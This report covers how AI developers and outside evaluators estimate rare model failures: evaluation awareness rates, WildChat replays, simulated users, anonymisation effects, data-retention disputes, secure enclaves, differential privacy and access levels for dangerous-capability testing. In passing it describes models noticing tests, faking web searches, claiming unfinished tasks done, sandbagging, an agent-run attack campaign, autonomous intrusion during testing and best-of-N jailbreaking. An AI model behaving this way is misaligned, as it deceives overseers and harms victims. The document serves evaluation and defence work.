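A more capable model showed evaluation awareness more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the comparison with them is inexact, and 9.6% is still far below the 41% to 51% that Apollo Research found in its own tests of Astra. But the near-perfect match in GPT-5.2's chats clearly doesn't hold for every model and setting.

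Test awareness could explain why Astra looked safer than Sol, with 34 serious flags against 73. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't exclude tasks where a model noticed the test but didn't write that down.

### WildChat instead of private data

WildChat is a public set of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Anyone who can query a new model can replay these conversations with it.

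Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated failure rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an average error would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with private data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

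Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. When the grader couldn't read the reasoning, WildChat's average error on misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1. With so few categories, the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate analysis with five models, including the older o3, and 19 categories, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. Their average error on misalignment was 3.6 with access to the reasoning and 4.0 without it. The increase was uneven, and the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal the model's uncertainty.

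WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6, because these are six of the eight misalignment categories, so the two figures probably measure error differently. It is still plausible that WildChat does worse on these categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model little chance to misreport a long task.

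Yet WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote its messages at least a year before the behaviour existed. Old conversations can therefore expose a new failure if the requests that trigger it are ordinary enough.

Sample size limits WildChat just as it limits private data. By the rule of three, 100,000 replies can reveal failure rates down to about 0.003%. Replaying all one million conversations would lower that limit to 0.0003%, which is still 30 times too high to detect a one-in-10-million failure.

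A clear advantage of public data is that everyone can use the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Perhaps ordinary chats reveal a general quality that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider that common faults, such as making things up, may largely determine both rankings. The sample size favours this second explanation, because a failure rarer than about 0.03% might not appear once in 10,000 replies. It's also unclear whether WildChat predicts real failure rates equally well for other companies' models, since its users were all talking to ChatGPT's models.

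### Invented users

Testers who want longer or more recent conversations can have a language model play the user, which puts nobody's privacy at risk and gives them an unlimited supply. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic such conversations are. They took 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked on a single task over at least four messages, gave the same tasks to seven simulated users, and compared the simulated conversations with the real ones.

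Most of the simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. They gave more praise and volunteered more about themselves. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while one version of GPT-5.2 playing a user wrote about 2,100. Several simulated users made less than a third as many language errors as real users. A model trained on WildChat to imitate users was closer to real people on errors, but it wrote only 90 words per conversation and used a narrower vocabulary.

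Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice only when someone forgets to mention a second medicine, a simulated patient who describes everything clearly will never trigger the failure. But the researchers measured how realistic the conversations were, not how often the chatbot failed in them.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's success rates on retail tasks when it worked with simulated users and with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated users also exposed different kinds of failure than real users did, and were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A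 tester therefore can't correct for the simulation by assuming that the true failure rate is always higher.

Testers may not even know what a realistic conversation looks like. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test in which simulated users discuss their mental health with a chatbot. Clinicians rated the conversations for realism, but they may know therapy sessions best, and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

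Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Deployment simulation regenerates a single reply, so it can miss harm that builds up over repeated exchanges between a user and a new model. OpenAI uses simulated users to look for such harm in long conversations about self-harm and emotional dependence, but cautions that the resulting failure rates don't represent normal use.

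### What removing names does to a test

Private conversations also change before testers use them. When an automatic process replaces names, places and dates, the new model answers a slightly different message from the one the user sent. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues measured the effect on five models in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026). The largest model with a published size had 72 billion parameters. They replaced each identifying detail with a numbered label, so London might become "location 1" throughout a text.

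The models did somewhat worse on most of the 11 benchmarks. Scores fell by 22 to 47 percentage points on one that requires finding answers in supplied documents. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, all five models did at least as well as before. De-identification could therefore make a model look less reliable or more truthful than it is.

Replacing details with numbered labels did less damage than replacing them all with the same blank, which makes it impossible to tell a patient's sister from her doctor. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help. In a smaller experiment in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge compared answers to original and redacted prompts and preferred the answer to the original 75% to 80% of the time. The models were small, and each comparison used only 20 to 50 prompts.

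OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that de-identification may have caused false alarms and may have affected the two models differently. Comparing the two simulations would cancel the error if de-identification affected both models equally.

De-identification doesn't fully protect users either. The tool that Deußer and colleagues used found about 91% of identifying details. If a conversation contains ten such details and the tool misses each independently, there's a 61% chance that at least one remains. A tester who removes more to be safe also removes more of what the model needs, and the test will miss any failure that only a removed name or place would trigger.

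### Conversations missing from the sample

OpenAI's sample contained no opted-out users, temporary chats, enterprise customers or API traffic, so it missed the users who protect their privacy most carefully. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and some failures do the most harm on sensitive subjects. WildChat is even more selective, since its users agreed to let anyone read what they wrote.

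Suppose the excluded conversations make up 40% of all use, and a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies in the sample but 50 times in the excluded part. The overall rate is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26

per 100,000. A forecast of 10 would be too low by a factor of 2.6, slightly more than WildChat's average error, even if it were exactly right about the sampled users.

Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal the problem, because Williams and colleagues measured the real rates in traffic with the same exclusions. Both the forecast and the result would be 10. The figures of 1.75 and 2.44 also describe accuracy only for the people whose conversations OpenAI could use. To learn the rate among everyone else, someone would have to measure failures in the excluded conversations, perhaps by automatic monitoring where the provider still holds the records.

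## Whether failures can be found in records the tester cannot read

Some business customers don't let an AI provider keep their conversations. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system in which software searches these customers' records for misuse without letting the provider's employees read them. These systems monitor models that people are already using, so they don't replace testing before release. But a tester who wanted to use private records would also need someone to decide whether the software was right to flag a conversation that the tester can't read.

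### The dispute over 30-day retention

Under zero data retention, safety software checks each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

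Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Software that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that the same person keeps trying. Anthropic also cited government espionage and data extortion campaigns. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic later documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

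Anthropic let only a small group of approved reviewers open the stored conversations, and only if software flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

Many customers still objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms have made promises to their own clients, and some must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Thieves can also steal stored records, and courts can demand them. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that in the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new rule. Anthropic had expected the rule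 to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

OpenAI did not follow, and announced on 19 August that it would keep offering zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) included a preview of a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal a planned attack. OpenAI disagreed that its staff needed access to the conversations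 to notice this.

Bloomberg reported the day after OpenAI's post that Anthropic would soften its rule, and Anthropic confirmed this that week, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic formally announced it in September, and it was in public beta by late November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design the system, and that eligible customers could use Fable without retention until it was ready. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day rule still applies to organisations with zero data retention unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for the exemption.

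The two companies are now closer than they were in June, since both accept that someone has to keep the conversations for a while. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. "Zero data retention" has come to mean that the provider keeps nothing its staff can read, though the customer may be storing everything.

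### Who holds the records and who judges a flag

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI with encryption keys the customer controls | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud provider |
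| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read the flagged conversation | Approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

The table describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all its options switched on. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. The customer's security team then has to look up the conversations in its own records.

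OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

Customers who keep the records themselves also take on some of the cost. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and transferring the data. Staff time may be the larger expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. Most of the flags will be false alarms if real misuse is rare.

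### What the provider no longer learns

Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The customer's employees may do this better than the provider's. For example, a bank's security team would know if the bank had hired someone to attack its systems, whereas an outside reviewer would see only the attack.

Sending flags only to the customer works poorly, however, when the customer is the one misusing the model. A company wants to know if a thief is using a stolen password. But if its owners are using the model to develop malware, they learn from the flag that they have been noticed. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. It has to make that decision without seeing the conversation, though the customer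 can appeal by sharing more information.

A provider that can read flagged conversations can do more. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes software that adds instructions to a model's prompt, or stops it from responding, when a request looks harmful. Those steps don't need a human reader. But Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and acts against accounts, which is harder to do fairly without reading any conversations.

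The provider also loses a way to improve its grader. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use the customers' data to train its classifiers, the models that do the flagging. If a classifier wrongly flags a bank's routine security work as an attack a thousand times, the bank's staff will know, but Anthropic may not. Customers could partly fix this by reporting how many flags they confirmed and how many they dismissed. Anthropic could then calculate what share of flags is correct without seeing any conversation, but not how many failures the classifier missed, because nobody reads the conversations it didn't flag.

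When testers cannot read the records, they lose the most on failures that nobody has named, because a label can only mark a category that someone has already defined. Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 faked web searches, would not have fitted a list of attacks. Someone had to read examples to understand what the model was doing.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in August, noted that neither company had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for calling something unsafe. Gogia thinks such systems are feasible and that verifying them is the hard part. There is good reason to believe that looking across sessions helps, but no one has yet published a measurement of how much either system catches.

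A developer could use a similar arrangement to test a new model before release. OpenAI's deployment simulation left out enterprise customers because it could not use their conversations. Such a customer could let a program replay its stored conversations through the new model, grade the replies and return only the number of failures. If 200 customers each replayed 5,000 conversations, the developer would have a million replies. With no failures and a perfect grader, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million, or somewhat more because one customer's conversations tend to be alike. Customers who accept monitoring for attacks haven't agreed to this, so the developer would need separate permission. The records and the unreleased model would also have to be on the same machine, and neither side would want the other to control it.

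### How secure enclaves work

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's own administrator can't read. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a way to run a private model on private data with one. In outline:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key built into the chip.
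2. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it has approved. This check is called attestation.
3. If the check succeeds, the enclave fetches the encrypted model and receives the key to it.
4. The enclave decrypts the model inside its protected memory, out of reach of the computer's operating system and administrators.
5. The user sends private data to the enclave, which runs the model on it.

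Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. Red Hat extends the enclave to graphics processors that support the same kind of protection.

Enclaves could strengthen the promise that a provider's employees can't read customers' conversations. Safety software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it, wherever the conversation is stored. If only an internal rule stops employees from reading the decrypted text, the company can change that rule. With an enclave, customers can check which program handles their records and withhold the key if the program changes. Neither company's announcement explains whether its system works this way.

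OpenAI has at least considered combining enclaves and attestation with safety checks. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues for this in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali also lists problems with these designs, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Every update to a classifier changes its fingerprint, so someone has to approve the new version, perhaps while an attack is under way. When software breaks, engineers usually read the logs, which an enclave is supposed to prevent. A customer who appeals against a flag may have to reveal the conversation the system was built to hide.

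Attestation also doesn't measure how well a program works. A grader that misses half of all failures can still pass the check, so testers need to measure its accuracy on conversations for which they know the right answer. They also have to limit what the program can send out, since an approved program that returned whole conversations would not keep them private. And they have to trust the chip's manufacturer to have made the hardware secure.

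### Keeping both the test and the model secret

Evaluators also have data they want to keep private. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions. The retention rule was meant to make the model safer in use, but it prevented an independent test of the model.

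The foundation had earlier faced a similar problem with OpenAI's o3. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) report in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it tested the model on "semi-private" questions and withheld its most closely guarded set, because the questions had to pass through an interface that OpenAI operated. A company that sees the questions could train its model on them, and one that knows how evaluators calculate the score could build its model to do well on it.

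Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs. *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if both

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ

contain something. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer doesn't want to release. The developer may want to see the questions behind a reported failure, which the evaluator doesn't want to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the usual ways of arranging outside evaluations handle this badly, and protect evaluators worst of all.

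An enclave could let an evaluator test a model without holding its weights or showing the developer the questions. The developer and the evaluator would first approve the program that runs the test and the results that may leave the enclave. The developer would then supply the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator would do the same with the questions.

The enclave could also show which model the evaluator had tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer might submit one version for testing and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This could be a fingerprint of the weights, if the developer proves that the released model has the same fingerprint.

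Keeping the evaluator's questions secret hinders work on rare failures less than keeping users' conversations secret does. The evaluator wrote the questions and can be allowed to read the answers, so it can sort real failures from false alarms. The developer has to see a failure to repair it, but the evaluator doesn't have to reveal the whole test. If the model fails on three of 100,000 questions, the evaluator can hand over those three and keep the other 99,997 for testing the next model.

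Someone testing whether a model will help to make a pathogen sends much the same requests as someone trying to make one, and the developer can't watch for this kind of misuse by the evaluator if the enclave hides the requests. The developer then has to rely on choosing evaluators carefully and limiting what leaves the enclave.

### What differential privacy hides

When the records belong to users, even a count can identify someone. If a clinic reports one conversation about self-harm in a week when only one patient used its chatbot, the staff know whose it was.

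Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. It guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor:

probability with the record ≤ e^*ε* × probability without it

Here *ε* is the privacy level, and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

This guarantee conflicts directly with the search for a single failure. Suppose a tester sees only the noisy result and raises an alarm if it looks high enough. Let *α* be the chance of an alarm when the records contain no failure. Adding one failure adds one record, and the alarm depends only on the result, so the chance of an alarm can rise to at most

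e^*ε* × *α*

With *ε* = 1 and a 5% false alarm rate, the tester has at most about a 14% chance of noticing the failure. No statistical test can do better, because this limit follows from the privacy guarantee. To have a 95% chance at the same false alarm rate, the tester would need an *ε* of at least 2.9, and one person's record could then make some results 19 times as likely.

Several failures are much easier to detect. Two records can change the probability by a factor of e^2*ε*, which raises the limit to 37%, and with three the formula gives about 100% and hardly restricts the tester at all. The chances below are for a common method that adds noise averaging one conversation in size to the count, with *ε* = 1:

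| Failures in the records | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% |

Differential privacy barely affects a large test of how often a failure occurs. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a billion conversations contain about 100 failures. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by 10, while the noise added for privacy typically moves it by 1.4. Grading errors would usually matter far more than either.

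Counting more kinds of failure requires more noise. Suppose the tester counts 20 kinds, and one conversation might contain all of them. To keep the overall guarantee at *ε* = 1, each count needs about 20 times as much noise. A typical error is then 28 failures, and the tester would need a noisy count of about 46 before raising an alarm at the 5% false-alarm rate.

Detection also depends on whether the guarantee protects each conversation or each user. Someone who tries 300 variations of a forbidden request leaves 300 records, which are easy to detect if the guarantee covers each record separately. If it covers everything a user does, the 300 attempts count as one record and the 14% limit applies again. This stronger guarantee would hide the attacks that led Anthropic to keep conversations for 30 days.

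These limits apply only to people who see only the noisy results. Inside an enclave, a program can count failures exactly, block a dangerous reply or alert the customer whose records it is reading, and then add noise to the figures it sends to anyone else. OpenAI's alerts, however, show the company a category and a severity for a particular customer's activity. If one conversation can reliably set off such an alert, the alert can't also be differentially private at a strict level. OpenAI promises that its staff won't see the content, which is a weaker protection than hiding whether a particular conversation took place.

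### Minimum group sizes

Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, takes a simpler approach to privacy. A language model summarises conversations, software groups the similar ones, and a model describes what each group has in common. Clio hides any group with too few conversations or users.

A minimum group size can hide rare failures that a noisy count would reveal. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations and a failure occurs once in 10 million. A sample of 100 million conversations would contain about ten cases, and the tool would hide them all. A differentially private count at *ε* = 1 would almost certainly reveal that the sample contained some cases. Even a sample of a billion conversations would have only about an even chance of reaching the minimum.

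A large disadvantage of the noisy count, however, is that someone must first define what to count. Clio can describe a group of conversations that nobody expected, without an analyst reading them, but this reveals failures only if they end up in a group of their own. Calculator hacking occurred in answers to ordinary questions, so software that groups conversations by topic might have scattered the cases among thousands of harmless requests for help with arithmetic.

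Minimum group sizes also don't provide the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does. If the minimum is 100 conversations, someone who knows about 99 of those in a group and sees the group appear learns that at least one more exists. The group's description may reveal more than a count would, especially if the group is small. A tester could lower the minimum to five to find rarer failures, but a description might then cover only five people's conversations, and any detail in it would be easier to trace to one of them.

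## How much access a test for dangerous capabilities needs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out severe harm, such as a cyberattack, or give someone serious help with it. Evaluators and developers often argue about access as if one amount suited every such test. But people use the tests to support at least five different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Least access | Records of real use |
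|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | One verified success | Inputs and outputs | None |
| The model can't do it | Failure despite strong efforts to bring the ability out | A version that doesn't refuse, fine-tuning, several weeks | None |
| The model makes people more capable | A randomised trial | Inputs and outputs of one fixed version for the whole trial | None |
| Its safeguards hold | Skilled attacks that fail | The full system, and each safeguard separately | Few or none |
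| It misbehaves at a given rate in use | A large sample that resembles real use | The version people use | Many, or results calculated from them |

### Showing that a model can do something

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they did this autonomously. The incident was enough to show that the models were capable of it, without a sample of user conversations.

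Verifying that a model has succeeded is often difficult. Testers can run malware on an isolated computer to see if it works, but they can't responsibly make a dangerous pathogen to check a model's instructions. Instead, they use harmless substitutes or ask experts to judge the instructions, and either method can mislead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators sometimes overestimate a danger, and that more time and context help them avoid this. They may overestimate a model's hacking ability, for example, if it solved an exercise only because the solution was already online.

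Anyone with an account can test whether a public model will succeed at a dangerous task. An evaluator who wants to influence the release needs access before then, and usually a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Showing that a model can't do something

If a tester fails to get a dangerous result, a better tester might still succeed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore treat test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests never credit a model with more than it can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold is

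1 − e^(−*kd*)

where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the model has gone past the threshold. For a 95% chance, *kd* must be about 3, for the same reason that 3 appears in the rule of three. With *k* = 1, a model would have to be three levels past the threshold before testers could count on noticing. With *k* = 3, one level would be enough.

Gaps in the tests make this worse. If no test covers levels 6 to 8, a model at level 7.9 will appear to be at level 6 or below. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity of real tests will usually be hard, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about gaps than for certifying a model.

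Testers can increase a test's sensitivity by improving elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers tried GPT-5 in cybersecurity and biology with and without its safety measures. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

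Some elicitation is too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review the method and results rather than repeat the experiment. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its process in response to some of the recommendations. Detailed information can therefore partly replace access to the model, but reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as described.

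Even a yes-or-no answer from the developer can help outside testers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals very little about the developer's work, but if the developer can't make it, the testers learn that their own methods may have been too weak to bring out the model's full capabilities.

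### Measuring how much a model helps people

A model may answer expert questions correctly without enabling anyone to do anything new. Researchers measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they use the model, by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving only one group the model, and comparing the results.

Suppose 5% of people succeed at a dangerous task without a model and 10% succeed with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

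(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

people, or 860 in total. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 340 per group. Larger effects are much easier to detect, and a rise from 5% to 20% takes only about 75 people per group.

A trial involving real laboratory work was about that size. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet between June and August 2025. The tasks represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

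With so few successes, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. The trial therefore rules out a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 20% for people like these, but not a rise to 12%. If the models had really raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

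The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% at growing cells. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it gives some reason to expect a modest benefit.

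The effect was much clearer for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The studies probably differ partly because laboratory work also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. The wet-lab trial's main outcome was also so rare that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

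Neither study needed records of chatbot users. Evaluators running such a trial mainly need time and a version of the model that stays the same throughout. A trial that lasts from June to August won't fit into the few weeks or days that evaluators usually get before a release, so its results will apply to an older model. By December 2026, developers had released much more capable models than those available in mid-2025, and we can infer little about them from the null result.

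As a faster substitute, OpenAI has given biology experts a version of its model that answers any request and asked them to judge how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. A panel can do this before a release, but its results are opinions about what a novice could do, and experts may forget which steps beginners find difficult.

### Testing whether safeguards hold

A chatbot's safeguards may include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and monitoring that leads to banned accounts. Testers need access to the complete system because attackers will face all of it. But testing each layer separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

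Suppose the model refuses 99% of attacks and a filter blocks 99%. If their failures were independent, one attack in 10,000 would succeed, and 1,000 attacks on the complete system would probably all fail. With access to each layer separately, the tester can run the same 1,000 attacks against both and expect about ten to get past each one. The tester also has to check whether the same attacks get past both, since the layers may share weaknesses.

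Testers also need to know whether an answer obtained through an attack is any good, since some tricks that stop a model from refusing also make it less competent. They can check by asking a version without safeguards the same question.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given this kind of help to government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI. The testers received several versions of the companies' filters, along with design details, the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses. This information would also be useful to criminals, so developers have good reason to share it with only a few organisations.

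Protecting the tester's questions can also interfere with the test. OpenAI offers zero data retention to outside evaluators who need it, but those evaluators would have to use ordinary retention to test any safeguard that compares stored conversations.

### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

Of the five claims, only the one about a failure rate in use clearly needs data representative of that use. But an outside evaluator doesn't have to hold the records if a program the evaluator trusts can return the counts.

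The relevant users may also be the developer's own employees. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo Research is assessing a claim that models have not tried to subvert human control during internal use. Records of that use contain little about customers' private lives but much about unreleased products, so the main objection to sharing them is commercial secrecy.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard packages of access, so that companies and evaluators can say more precisely what they are offering or asking for. Each level includes everything in the one before:

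| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Inputs, outputs and chain of thought; versions from different points in training; a version that doesn't refuse; filters on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | Activations and gradients, custom training goals, direct access to filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, filter design and performance | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
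| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The system prompt in Level 1 contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The gradients in Level 3 show how small changes to a model's parameters or inputs would change its output.

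The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't list what that includes. It describes three standards that could count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match best practice to Level 1, the state of the art to Level 2, and more innovative processes to Level 3. This mapping is their interpretation, and they caution that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

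The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outside evaluators more time than that. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

Level 1 is more demanding than the label "black-box" suggests, because it includes the chain of thought and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It would be enough to show many dangerous abilities and to run an uplift trial, if the evaluators had more than 20 days. Showing convincingly that a model lacks an ability will often require the fine-tuning in Level 2. None of the levels includes records of real use. That omission is reasonable in a framework for capability tests, but it means that even an evaluator with Level 3 access, the highest level, couldn't estimate how often a released model misbehaves.

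Another standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the amount of access required depends on the claim being tested. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. Evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each form of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about what is sufficient.

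### Short windows and shared limits

In practice, many evaluators get much less access. Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits are too low for large tests.

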